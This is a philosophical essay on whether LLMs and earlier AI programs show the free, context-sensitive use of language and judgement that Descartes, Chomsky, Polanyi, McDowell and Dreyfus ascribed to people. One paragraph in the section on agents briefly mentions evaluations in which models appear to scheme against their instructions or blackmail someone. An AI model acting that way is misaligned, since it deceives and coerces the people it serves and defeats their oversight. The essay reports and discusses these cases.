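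Carchidi calls LLMs only weakly unbounded. They can produce new strings of words without limit, but strong unboundedness means producing an unlimited range of pairs of form and meaning, which express thoughts. He gives three reasons to doubt that LLMs do this. The models make things up and follow instructions inconsistently, they do not learn language by living in the world, and a 2025 study found that OpenAI's o3 model failed to represent basic principles of linguistic structure.

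Finally, he says LLMs' replies are appropriate only in a functional sense. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, so the answers serve a goal people have set. In his view, an LLM cannot choose words for their appropriateness, because the input causes everything it produces.

The evidence about unboundedness is the weakest part of this argument. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false but still pairs a form with a meaning, so an LLM's made-up facts are not evidence that its sentences lack meaning. How a system learned a language does not settle what it can now express, and a result about one model from 2025 may not hold for its successors. Carchidi also cites an experiment in which Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early LLM, on artificial languages that no human community could have. The models learned these less well than natural languages, but they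 did learn them, and Carchidi counts that as a difference from people, who can treat such a language only as a puzzle. This difference is much more relevant to whether LLMs are good models of human learning, the main subject of his 2024 paper, than to whether an LLM can express a thought.

### Prompts and questions

Carchidi's case depends mostly on stimulus control, so it matters whether a prompt causes an LLM's reply in a way that a question does not cause a person's. He says that circumstances elicit human speech but do not cause it. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its reply *y* is therefore a function of three things:

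$$y = f(\theta, x, r)$$

Here *θ* stands for the numbers the model learned in training, *x* for the text it has received and *r* for the random numbers used in picking words. If all three stay the same, then in principle the reply does too, though in practice small differences in how computers run the model can change it. Experimenters cannot put a person back into exactly the same state and ask the question again, so they have no comparable evidence about whether the person would give the same reply.

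A prompt alone does not determine an LLM's reply, since two models can answer the same prompt differently, and so can one model on two occasions. An observer generally cannot predict the words from the prompt without running the model. Chomsky's objection to Skinner, that nobody can identify the controlling stimulus until the response arrives, therefore applies quite well to an LLM. An observer can predict that the model will reply, but could predict the same of a person working at an information desk.

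Carchidi could answer that the model's internal state and the prompt together control its output, and in 2024 he did write that "internal and external stimuli" together control LLMs. But in 2025 he wrote that calling a brain state the stimulus that controls human speech would empty the word "stimulus" of its meaning. He can't consistently hold both positions. If internal states count as stimuli, a person's brain may control what the person says. If they don't, the prompt would have to control the LLM by itself, which it doesn't do.

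Cordemoy supports Carchidi less here than he appears to. Carchidi's 2024 paper quotes him as looking for signs unrelated to a body's state or its "conversation", which sounds like a demand that speech should not depend on what the other person has said. The English text of 1668 has "conservation", meaning self-preservation. This fits the context, because Cordemoy has been discussing bodies that seek food and warmth and avoid danger. He wanted to exclude cries that merely reflect bodily need. He also wanted replies to be closely connected with what he had said, so a reply that depended on his words would have counted in its favour.

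A plain chatbot still differs from a person in that it does nothing until someone writes to it. A person left alone goes on thinking and may bring up a new subject.

### Agents that keep working

AI agents, which are LLMs that can use tools and act repeatedly towards a goal, make this difference smaller. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, an unsigned manuscript from 2026, extends the argument to them. One of its examples is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which gathers context, acts, checks the results and repeats. The process begins with a user's prompt and ends when the agent has verified its results and the user adds nothing more. The manuscript also examines a catalogue of eighteen agent designs and finds that the agent serves identifiable human goals in every one. Even an agent that anticipates what its user will want does so from data it receives.

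Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in January 2026, looks like a harder case because agents published more than 120,000 posts within days, and some discussed forming unions or founded a religion called Crustafarianism. But people had to register the agents and direct them to post on particular subjects, and a "heartbeat" function periodically prompted them to take part. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* concludes that the agents' behaviour was still a function of their inputs.

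This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the agents had started talking of their own accord. It is less convincing for an agent that receives one instruction on Monday and is still working on Thursday, when most of its input consists of its own notes and the results of its own actions. The instruction explains why the agent is working on the project, but little of what it writes on Thursday. An employee with a week-long assignment is in a similar position, and nobody would say that the manager's email controls everything the employee says. If control means only that a chain of causes leads back to something outside the speaker, then people's speech may well be controlled too, since its causes include their upbringing and education.

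The manuscript also discusses tests in which models appear to scheme against their instructions or to blackmail someone. It argues that this behaviour is a function of the test environment, not a sign that a model has inclinations of its own, and that a model which does not do what people want is malfunctioning. That may be right about these cases. But if obedience shows that a model is under control and disobedience shows only that it is faulty, no behaviour could count as evidence of freedom.

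### Judging appropriateness from outside

Chomsky's account of appropriateness relies on other people in the conversation recognising that a remark fits. By this measure, many replies from LLMs are appropriate. Carchidi rejects the measure for LLMs because their replies have the wrong kind of origin, so his objection to their appropriateness depends on his claim about stimulus control and adds little to it. Training on people's ratings does not make appropriateness merely functional either, since parents correct what children say, and adults learn from other people's reactions what to say at a funeral.

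*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* explicitly separates creativity from behaviour. It grants that an OpenAI model produced a new and correct disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, but it classes this as productivity, the power to make new structures, rather than creativity. It says the verdict would be the same even if the model understood that its disproof was correct. Two identical conversations could then receive opposite verdicts, depending on what produced them. Descartes and Cordemoy, by contrast, offered a way for an observer to judge a body from what it said, without seeing inside it.

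Some critics object to looking behind the conversation at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ground of Reason*, an online discussion of Carchidi's essay that Wayfarer (2025) opened, a contributor called sime argued that intelligence is not an inherent property that a test could detect. On this view, to call someone intelligent is to say that communication with them worked. This seems too permissive, because a recorded announcement can communicate successfully. Other researchers hold the more moderate view that LLMs provide the first workable scientific models of the creative aspect of language, since they reply fluently and suitably by mechanisms that people can study. If so, Chomsky was wrong to expect the problem to stay a mystery, although showing that human brains use similar mechanisms would take further evidence.

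### Whether the argument assumes free will

Carchidi's contrast between people and LLMs requires human speech to be free of causes in some sense that an LLM's output is not. A physicalist can deny that it is. The philosopher Georges Rey, whom the 2026 manuscript quotes, holds that human speech is "every bit as 'compelled'" as the motions of a machine. Its causes may just be too numerous and tangled to trace, like those that move a leaf in the wind.

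The manuscript replies that Rey's side assumes what it needs to prove. It argues that nobody has identified causes that determine what people will say, and that labelling whatever came before a remark as its cause explains nothing. It adds that even a complete map of the brain processes in speaking and hearing would not explain why a remark is appropriate. This is a reasonable objection to treating determinism as established, but the failure to find such causes is weak evidence that there are none, particularly in an organ as complicated as the brain. The manuscript also accepts that a scientific explanation of ordinary speech may exist.

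Stimulus-freedom can be read as a weak condition or a strong one. On the weak reading, speech has no fixed connection with the speaker's surroundings. People meet this condition, but an LLM that gives varied and unpredictable replies seems to come close, and a long-running agent comes closer. On the strong reading, nothing determines what a speaker says, including the state of the brain. LLMs don't meet this condition, apart from whatever their random numbers contribute, but nobody has shown that people meet it either. Many philosophers also think that an action can be free even if it has causes, provided that it comes from the agent's own reasons. If they are right, finding a cause for an LLM's reply does not by itself show that the reply is unfree.

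Carchidi doubts that future AI could use language as people do, but he calls it an open question. In 2024 he accepted that silicon might in principle support the ability, and imagined a machine that acted without people prompting or constantly correcting it. His argument is therefore about present LLMs, not machines in general. Even if he is right that LLMs lack freedom, they might still handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. The 2026 manuscript predicts that LLMs will go on contributing to mathematics, and suggests that a system tethered to its inputs can be useful because it behaves mechanically.

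## No rulebook for every circumstance: Turing's reply and the uncodifiability of reason

Another argument that people are not machines is that nobody could write down the rules they live by. Turing discussed this in 1950 as the "argument from informality of behaviour". In his example, a driver has a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault makes both lights come on together. The driver might decide that stopping is safest, but that decision could cause some new difficulty later. Turing agrees that it seems impossible to provide rules of conduct for every eventuality, even those arising from traffic lights, but he denies that this shows people are not machines.

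### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. If each person had a definite set of rules of conduct for regulating their life, people would be no better than machines.
2. There are no such rules.
3. So people are not machines.

With *R* for "people have such rules" and *M* for "people are machines", the form is

$$R \rightarrow M, \quad \neg R, \quad \text{so } \neg M$$

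This form is invalid. If an animal is a dog, it is a mammal. A cat is not a dog, but it does not follow that a cat is not a mammal. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent. Turing calls it an "undistributed middle", which is strictly a different mistake, as in "all cats are mammals, all dogs are mammals, so all cats are dogs". He doubts that anyone puts the argument quite this way, but he thinks people rely on it.

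Reversing premise 1 makes the argument valid, but there is no reason to believe the new premise, "If people were machines, they would have a complete set of rules of conduct." A clock is a machine, and it has no rules of conduct. Turing suspects that the argument appeals to people because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that a person can be aware of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a human body, and Turing's example is "if you pinch him he will squeak".

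Replacing "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour" throughout makes the argument valid but leaves premise 2 unsupported. Turing accepts that anything such laws regulate is some sort of machine, and that any machine of that sort has such laws, so a complete absence of laws would show that people are not machines. But the traffic light example shows only that the driver's precepts don't cover every situation. It gives no reason to think that the driver's nerves and muscles stop obeying laws of nature when both lights come on. Scientists can look for laws of behaviour only by observation, and Turing knows of no circumstances in which they could say that they had searched enough and there were none.

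He supports this with a challenge. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. There are about 10^16 such numbers. At two seconds each, a thousand years of uninterrupted testing would cover about 16 billion of them, or one in every 630,000, and the observer would still have to guess the program from that sample. Someone who watched the machine for centuries might therefore conclude that no law governed it, even though a simple one determines every reply.

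The challenge assumes that the observer sees only the numbers that go in and come out. Brain scientists can also look inside, so a long failure to find laws with good instruments would be some evidence that none exist. Still, Turing needs to show only that such a failure is weak evidence, and his example shows that.

It does not show that a digital computer could do what people do, because "machine" here covers anything regulated by laws of nature. Turing notes that such a machine need not be a discrete-state machine, one that jumps between separate states as a digital computer does, and he says that the nervous system is not one. Elsewhere in the article he argues that the difference would not matter in conversation. He gives the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the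 analyser would print when asked for the value of π. But it could pick 3.14 most of the time and 3.12, 3.13, 3.15 or 3.16 now and then, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart. This is reasonable for π, where the right answer and the likely errors are known, but to imitate human conversation this way, somebody would first have to find the right probabilities.

### Michael Polanyi and the Manchester seminar

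Turing names no opponent in this part of his article. Gonçalves (2022), in *Can machines think?*, argues that he was answering Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who had turned to philosophy and social studies at Manchester. On 27 October 1949 the two men took part in a seminar on minds and computing machines in the university's philosophy department. (Historians disagree about who provoked the article as a whole. Jonathan Swinton emphasises the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, while Gonçalves gives parts to Jefferson, Polanyi and the physicist Douglas Hartree.)

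The minutes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, support Gonçalves on this point. Turing remarked that when he does a sum on the blackboard, he consciously follows a method while a neural mechanism operates unconsciously, and that people should keep the two apart. This is very close to his later distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour. Polanyi took him to mean that the mind could ultimately be specified, and objected that a machine is fully specifiable while a mind is not. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that finding the program would be impossible even in quite a simple machine, which anticipates his Manchester challenge.

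Before the seminar, Polanyi had circulated a statement, which Blum (2010) published with a commentary in *Michael Polanyi*. Much of it concerns Gödel's theorem, but it also makes an argument about everyday judgement that is better than the one Turing refuted. Polanyi recalls attempts in France and Switzerland to bind judges to a strict application of the law. They failed because a system of interpretations inevitably grew up around the codes. He concludes that no explicit rules can guarantee their own sensible application to particular cases. Immanuel Kant had explained that a rule for applying rules would itself need applying, so at some point a person has to use judgement, which he describes as a talent that can be practised but not taught. Polanyi infers that no machine can embody this judgement.

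This argument rests on the premise that a computing machine can do only what exact rules can specify, and on the claim that exact rules cannot specify judgement, so it does not deny the antecedent. But the premise and the claim concern different kinds of rules. A judge needs judgement to apply a statute because its words leave cases open. A computer's circuits cause each step without interpreting the instructions, so Kant's regress does not arise. The machine may still decide a case badly, but that would be because its program was bad, not because it lacked a further rule for applying the program.

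Polanyi's last step is also hasty. If people acquire judgement by practice, a machine that improves with practice might acquire it too. Turing devoted a quarter of his article to such machines.

Wolfe Mays, a philosopher who attended the seminar, later defended Polanyi on different grounds. Blum reports that Mays thought Turing was equating the mind with the brain, whereas Polanyi had said only that the mind is unspecifiable. On that reading, finding every law of the brain would not refute Polanyi, but Polanyi's claim also would not show that a machine could never behave as people do.

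### McDowell on virtue

Thirty years later, the philosopher John McDowell gave the best-known modern version of the idea that no set of rules covers every case. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) is about ethics and does not discuss computers. McDowell thinks that any reasonably adult moral outlook is uncodifiable, meaning that it cannot be written down as a set of general principles from which a good person, given the facts of a case, deduces what to do. However carefully someone drafted such a code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong. This could happen without any change of mind, because the code would never have captured what they thought.

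McDowell's main example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that someone else has a right, and sparing feelings would be unfair. In another case, a person misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Their concern for the friend explains this, but they had other concerns that might have led them to the party. They chose to comfort the friend because they saw the friend's trouble as the salient fact. McDowell thinks no ranking of concerns drawn up beforehand could replace this ability to see what matters in a particular case.

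A defender of principles might instead propose rules that only identify reasons, such as "a friend's distress always counts in favour of helping". Such rules could hold without exception, but they would not determine what to do when reasons conflict, which is where McDowell says codification fails.

McDowell expects readers to resist, because they assume that someone who acts consistently must be following a principle that somebody could state. He answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that a pupil who has been told to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then continues 1,004, 1,008. Everything he wrote before is compatible with this continuation. So even where there is a rule, the pupil's past performance and his own statement of the rule do not guarantee that he will go on as others do. McDowell holds that people's confidence in one another rests on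 a shared sense of what is similar to what. He also points out that people need little teaching. A teacher shows a few cases and says something about why they come out as they do, and pupils go on to new cases by themselves. Supposing that they guessed a universal formula from so few examples would not make this any less remarkable.

McDowell calls it a myth that an inner psychological mechanism keeps people on the rails, but in the same passage he allows that there might be good scientific grounds, based on a *physiological* mechanism, for expecting people not to go astray. He objects that no mechanism explains what makes a continuation correct. He could accept everything Turing says about laws of behaviour, even though his view sounds like an argument against machine minds.

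### Davidson and Child on strict laws

Donald Davidson's conclusion is even less helpful to someone who wants to show that minds cannot be physical. He argued that no strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions, connect mental states with physical ones. Suppose a man opens the fridge, looks at the turkey and shuts the door. An observer might decide that he is not hungry, then learn that he believes the turkey belongs to his flatmate, and reinterpret what he did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism*, Davidson thought that people attribute beliefs and desires by trying to find one another largely rational, and that they may always have to revise those attributions in light of new evidence. Physical descriptions don't have to make their objects come out rational, so he did not expect the two kinds of description to be tightly connected.

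Davidson combined this with two other principles, that mental events cause physical events and that every cause and its effect fall under some strict law. The man's decision causes his arm to move, so a strict law must cover both events. There are no strict laws about decisions, so the law must be physical, which means that the decision also has a physical description and is a physical event. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains, Davidson used the absence of laws connecting kinds of mental and physical events to show that each individual mental event is physical. His conclusion is close to the opposite of Descartes's, who argued from the flexibility of reason to an immaterial soul.

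William Child linked Davidson's claim to uncodifiability in *Anomalism, uncodifiability, and psychophysical relations* (1993). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Anomalous Monism*, he argues that the generalisations people use to understand one another are rules of thumb, and that applying them to a case takes a great deal of detail about the context. He also argues that people have no fixed set of ends to pursue in every choice, and no fixed set of values, such as simplicity and scope, to maximise when choosing between theories. Child thinks these considerations support the view that there are no strict laws of the mind, but do not prove it. A separate encyclopedia entry, also called *Anomalous Monism*, lists him among Davidson's critics who doubt that mental events come in separate units that anyone could match with physical ones.

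The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a strict law about striking a match would also need an enormous number of conditions, yet nobody concludes that matches fall outside the laws of physics. A law about minds could likewise include the ends and values that matter in a given context as further conditions. Child needs to explain why such a list could never be completed for minds if it could be for matches, and the encyclopedia finds no explanation in his argument.

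It makes a different objection to McDowell's 1985 paper, which also based the absence of strict laws on uncodifiability. Norms of reason concern what a person ought to think or do, whereas laws would concern what the person will think or do. People are sometimes irrational, so strict laws could exist even if the norms can't be codified. Turing had made almost the same point with his traffic light example.

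### A network whose designers wrote no rules

If reason is uncodifiable, that seriously threatens the usual method of programming, which Turing describes as asking a person how they do something and translating the answer into instructions. The method fails where the person cannot give a complete answer, a point Dreyfus later pressed against AI. But Turing also wanted to allow for machines that work even though their builders, who designed them largely by experiment, cannot satisfactorily describe how. He proposed educating a simple "child machine", whose teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. In a later text that Proudfoot (2020) quotes in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, he suggested a competent schoolmaster who was *forbidden* any detailed knowledge of the machine's workings.

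Modern neural networks fit this description quite well. Suppose that a company wants to detect unkind messages. A list of banned words will not do, because "You're a genius" is kind to someone who has just mended the fridge and unkind to someone who has just dropped the turkey. So the developers collect many thousands of messages, each with its context and a verdict from human readers, and train a network on them. Training adjusts each of the network's numbers, or weights, by a small step:

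$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here *E* measures how far the network's verdicts are from the readers', the fraction is the rate at which *E* changes as the weight *w* changes, and *η* sets the size of the step. The developers wrote this rule, but it has nothing to do with kindness, and they could also use it to train a network to recognise cats.

One might object that the finished network *is* a code, since its weights and arithmetic are a finite set of rules that gives a verdict on every message. Whether this matters depends on what "uncodifiable" rules out. McDowell's evidence is that when people try to state their outlook in general principles, the principles go wrong somewhere. This evidence concerns rules that a person could formulate and apply. A billion weights are not rules of that kind, and are much closer to Turing's laws of behaviour. The network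 could therefore agree with thoughtful readers about nearly every message even if kindness is as uncodifiable as McDowell says.

A stronger thesis would be that no finite procedure gives the right verdict in every possible case. If that were true, every digital computer would get some cases wrong, because every program is finite. But nobody has shown that it is true. Even if someone did, people get cases wrong too, so a defender of the thesis would still have to show that machines must do worse than people.

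McDowell's discussion of Wittgenstein suggests a better reason for doubt. Any finite set of examples fits many ways of going on, and in his view human pupils go on alike because they share a nature and a way of life. A network shares neither, so it might match the readers on every message in its training set and then, on a new kind of message, do the equivalent of writing 1,004 after 1,000 when told to keep adding 2. The risk is real, and developers do find networks that have learned something other than what they intended. But a network could still learn to go on as people do, because the readers' verdicts carry a good deal of information about what people find similar, and more varied examples leave fewer ways to go wrong. Developers can find out how far a given network has learned this only by testing it on cases it has not seen.

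## Dreyfus: knowing what is relevant

Turing's driver, who sees red and green lights at once, has to work out what matters without a rule. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s and later at Berkeley, thought that the AI researchers of the time would fail to reproduce this everyday ability. Most of them tried to produce intelligence by storing facts about the world as symbols and applying explicit rules to them. Dreyfus believed such programs would do well only where someone had decided in advance which facts could matter.

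Dreyfus (1965) first made the case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation. It lists three things that people do and digital programs don't. People keep many possibilities at the edge of awareness without examining them, which he calls "fringe consciousness". They distinguish the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. They also tolerate ambiguity, making a word or a goal only as definite as the occasion requires. He concluded that significant progress on much of intelligent activity would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing prototype.

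The report quotes Descartes's remark that no machine could have enough organs for all the occurrences of life, and Dreyfus interprets the organs as a machine's "states". This was not the best way to update Descartes, because computers have plenty of states. Dreyfus's own argument is instead about how a machine that holds a lot of information could find the part it needs.

### Why storing more facts does not help

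Dreyfus's favourite example is betting on horses. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. Dreyfus admits that a program with the same information might do better than the average bettor. But sometimes the result depends on something else, such as the horse being allergic to goldenrod, a common weed, or the jockey having just quarrelled with the owner. (In the University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), the jockey has the allergy.) A human bettor does not have to think of goldenrod beforehand to see that it matters when told about the allergy.

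The obvious remedy is to store facts about allergies and quarrels too. The program then has to find the few facts that bear on today's race, and it can't do so by examining them singly, because the goldenrod beside the track matters only in combination with the allergy. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, had hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough for common sense. The number of pairs among 300,000 facts is

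$$\frac{300{,}000 \times 299{,}999}{2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{10}$$

A program that checked a million pairs of facts per second would need twelve and a half hours to check them all. Checking every combination of three facts at the same rate would take more than 140 years. Every fact the programmer adds makes the search longer.

A programmer could instead label the facts, so that the program retrieves only those marked "horse racing". The philosopher Charles Taylor, whose extended version of the example Dreyfus adopted, points out that useful facts will often lack the label. For example, people tend to do badly just after a close relative dies, which matters if the jockey's mother died yesterday. But this fact could matter in countless other situations, so nobody would think to label it "horse racing". If the program followed associations from "horse" and "jockey", it would retrieve far too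 much, including, Taylor says, everything it has stored about centaurs. The program therefore either examines too many facts to finish in time, like Dennett's robot with the bomb, or excludes one that may decide the race.

Sometimes the situation also determines what a fact means. In a 1974 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus discusses the sentence "The book is in the pen." People know the usual sizes of books and pens, so they normally take the pen to be an enclosure, such as a playpen. In a James Bond film, however, the book might well be in a fountain pen. A program that relied on the usual sizes would misinterpret the sentence there.

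### The regress of contexts

A programmer might write a rule for this, such as "in a nursery, a pen is probably a playpen." But then the program has to recognise a nursery. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Dreyfus describes a program that has to identify two dots in a picture as eyes. To do this, it must already have identified a face. To identify the face, it must separate features such as hair from shadows and highlights, which it can do only in a broader context, such as a domestic scene, where faces are likely. It can recognise that scene only if it attends to the people and not to the clouds.

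The argument has four steps:

1. Which facts are relevant depends on the context.
2. A program can recognise a context only by its features, using a rule.
3. Which features count, and so which rule applies, depends on a wider context.
4. So before it can recognise any context, the program must recognise a wider one, and so on without end.

Rules of thumb for narrowing the search do not help, Wheeler adds, because the program has to choose the right rule of thumb.

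Minsky's "frames", which he proposed in 1973 to represent stereotyped situations, ran into this difficulty. In a frame for a child's birthday party, the top level holds what is always true of such parties. The lower levels have slots for the details, each filled with a default, such as a cake with candles, until the program learns otherwise. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls wondering how a computer would pick out the birthday frame from the millions it would need. It would have to distinguish the party from a restaurant meal to work out that the guests should hand over presents and not money. If it used another frame to do this, it would need a way to select that frame too. Doug Lenat's CYC project, a vast database of common sense, tried to write out rules of relevance. According to the University of Houston notes, the attempt failed after more than a thousand rules.

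This regress is harder to stop than Polanyi's, because it concerns which rule to select rather than how to apply one. Dreyfus accepts that a program could stop it if some features had a fixed meaning and directly triggered the right context, as a red spot does for a stickleback. He thinks human life has no such features. A knife, for example, is a utensil at dinner, a surgical instrument in a hospital and a weapon in a fight.

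Step 3 is still too strong, because it assumes that a program has to settle the context before it can use any clues. It could instead keep several contexts in play and let each clue shift their probabilities. Suppose that dinner and a fight are equally likely at first, and that the program finds four independent clues, each only twice as likely at dinner. No clue has a fixed meaning, but together they make the odds

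$$2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 16$$

to 1 in favour of dinner. This breaks the regress for any given list of contexts and clues. It doesn't explain where the list comes from, and nobody at the time knew how to supply one for everyday life. Even Jerry Fodor, who defended the idea that thinking is computation, agreed with Dreyfus about the difficulty.

### Toy blocks and birthday presents

For a while, researchers avoided the difficulty by working in small artificial worlds. The most famous was that of SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, which carried out commands in ordinary English to move simulated blocks and pyramids. Many people hoped to make such worlds gradually more realistic and join them together. Dreyfus replied that SHRDLU handled context only because Winograd had removed almost all of it, leaving a manageable game.

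He contrasted it with Eugene Charniak's attempt, also at MIT, to program a computer to understand children's stories. Dreyfus called Charniak's program the latest striking failure. In one of the stories, two girls are shopping for Jack's birthday. One chooses a kite, and the other tells her that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. A child knows at once that "it" is the new kite. To work this out, a program needs information about presents, shops and why a boy might not want two kites.

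In 1988 Dreyfus returned to these small worlds in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, written with his brother Stuart, an operations researcher at Berkeley. They argue that the world of business or of the theatre makes sense only to someone who already understands everyday life, so no one could build such worlds separately and then combine them. Winograd himself lost faith in the approach and began teaching Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus's favourite philosopher, in a computer science course.

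The pattern of results is good evidence for part of what Dreyfus thought. He predicted where programs would succeed and where they would fail, and for decades they failed mostly where he expected. But those programs all used explicit rules and stored descriptions, so their failures are much weaker evidence about other kinds of program.

### The background

People do recognise birthday parties, so for them the regress must end somewhere. Dreyfus thought it ended in what he called the background, a familiarity with everyday life that is not itself a set of facts. He took the idea largely from Heidegger. A carpenter who is hammering uses the hammer with nails and boards to do a job for somebody, and does not normally think of it as an object of a certain shape and weight. Such connections extend a long way. Wheeler traces his own from a computer to his office, his paper and his academic career,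 and then through computer games to how long his son may play them and to the boy's football boots. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could finish listing these connections, and he thought people didn't need a list because they know their way around, much as they know how to walk.

In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus use the example of learning to drive to answer the objection that this know-how is only a large set of rules that people have forgotten learning. A beginner follows a rule, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. Later the driver also goes by the sound of the engine, which no one can describe adequately in words. With more experience, the driver notices more things that might matter than they can consider, and no instructor can list what to do in every situation, because situations differ in too many subtle ways. The driver copes by choosing a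 plan and ignoring whatever does not bear on it. Eventually even this choice becomes unnecessary, because the important features stand out. On this account, rules belong mainly to the early stages of learning a skill, and experience gradually replaces them with responses to whole situations.

The brothers found some support in the work of an opponent, Edward Feigenbaum, who built "expert systems", programs that apply specialists' rules. When he suggested a rule to a specialist, the specialist often replied that it was true, but that after seeing enough patients or rocks you find that it isn't. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge then "threatens to become ten thousand special cases". He supposed that experts had rules but no longer noticed them, as people no longer notice the steps in tying their shoes. An expert's inability to state the rules fits his theory as well as the brothers'. Programs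 built from experts' rules fell short of the experts, which counts somewhat in the brothers' favour. But ten thousand special cases would easily fit in a computer's memory, and a brain that has learned to drive must also store the skill in some physical form.

### Papert, Williams and the question of proof

Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague, wrote an early and very hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In the excerpt on The Daily Papert, he accuses Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that there is none. The accusation has some force, because Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that there would always be games of chess that people could win and machines could not, and computers now beat the best human players. Their success does not refute the argument about relevance, since the relevant facts in chess are fixed beforehand, but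 it does show that a machine can sometimes do without an ability that people need.

The philosopher Bernard Williams made the same point more generally when he reviewed Dreyfus's 1972 book in The New York Review of Books. He thought Dreyfus had confused the ability to tell the essential from the inessential with the experience of a problem suddenly organising itself around a promising approach. The ability is a large part of solving a problem, not a special human method for solving it, so saying that machines lack it just repeats the claim that they can't solve the problem. A machine may well be incapable of the experience, but Dreyfus had not shown that it would need it.

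Williams accepted that the regress ends in facts about human life and practice, but he saw no reason why these facts couldn't be explained. If scientists can explain them, it is unclear why nobody could build them, or a good enough approximation, into a machine. This seems to me the best of the early replies, because Williams accepts that the background exists and questions only why a machine couldn't have it. Williams also thought that Dreyfus ignored simpler cases. A machine as intelligent as an animal would already be a triumph, and Dreyfus's arguments about human culture did not show that such a machine was impossible.

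Dreyfus replied in 1974 that Williams had looked for a proof of impossibility, which the book had explicitly disclaimed. He held that a list of failures proved nothing about the future, but that optimists had to show how a program could either ignore the human context or include it. He also rejected the idea of building intelligence piece by piece. He thought a computer that answered questions about blocks but had no concept of giving or wanting would be less intelligent than a "calculating idiot". Williams apologised for not mentioning the disclaimer but kept his objections, because he thought much of the philosophy was of the wrong kind to show anything relevant, let alone prove it.

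### Neural networks and the right way to generalise

A neural network doesn't need anyone to write down the background, so it avoids much of Dreyfus's criticism. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus cautiously welcomed networks, arguing that if networks fulfilled their promise, they would show that a system can behave intelligently without a theory of the world, as Heidegger and Wittgenstein had held. The brothers noted that most of the units in one trained network did not correspond to any feature a person would recognise. They also noted that teaching such a network one more association could change what its units responded to, so its "features" were not fixed elements of the subject.

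Their main doubt was about generalisation. A useful network has to respond correctly to cases outside its training, which means treating them as the same type as some of the examples. The question is who decides what counts as the same type. Suppose that a network classifies situations described by ten yes-or-no features. There are 2^10, or 1,024, such situations. If it has learned the right answers to 1,000 of them, the number of ways to answer the remaining 24 is

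$$2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$$

All of these are consistent with the training data. When the network gives an unexpected answer, a critic can call it a mistake, but one could equally say that the network had learned a different definition of the type.

Designers deal with this by restricting the generalisations the network can learn. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought this acceptable for toy problems, but they argued that much of real-life intelligence consists in generalising in ways that suit the context. A network that can generalise only in ways its designer anticipated has the intelligence the designer built in for that context, but lacks the common sense to adapt to others. They suggested that a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to learn humanlike associations from its own experience. It would also need to share people's sense of which outputs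 are appropriate, which would require human needs and emotions and a humanlike body that could be injured.

The problem is a good one, but the Dreyfus brothers conclude too quickly from it that a network would need a body. People's shared sense of what is similar to what comes partly from their bodies and needs, but the brothers did not show that a network could acquire this sense only from the same source.

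### Robots, a video game and a rabbit

By 2007 several researchers had tried to design systems along Heidegger's lines, and Dreyfus examined three of these attempts. Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots at MIT that had no internal model of their surroundings and relied directly on their sensors. Dreyfus approved, since such a robot does not have to keep a description of the world up to date. But Brooks's robots responded only to a small, fixed set of features and did not learn. They avoided the frame problem because what was relevant to them never changed.

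Brooks later built a humanoid robot, Cog. Dennett took part in the project and optimistically suggested trying to make Cog want human company and praise, and even have a sense of humour. Dreyfus reports that Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. He says Dennett blamed a lack of graduate students and claimed that progress had only been slower than expected. Dreyfus thought the project rested on the mistaken assumption that insect and human intelligence lie on a continuum, so that improving a robot insect is progress towards a robot person. He compared this to calling the first monkey to climb a tree a step towards flight to the moon. His comparison is a fair warning against extrapolation, but the failure of one understaffed project doesn't show that Dennett was wrong.

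Philip Agre, working with David Chapman, wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game about kicking blocks of ice. Pengi represented things by their role in what it was doing, such as "the block I am about to kick", rather than as objects with positions and lists of properties. Dreyfus thought this came closer to how a carpenter deals with a hammer. But Agre had fixed both the roles and the responses in advance, so Pengi too learned nothing and never had to discover what was relevant.

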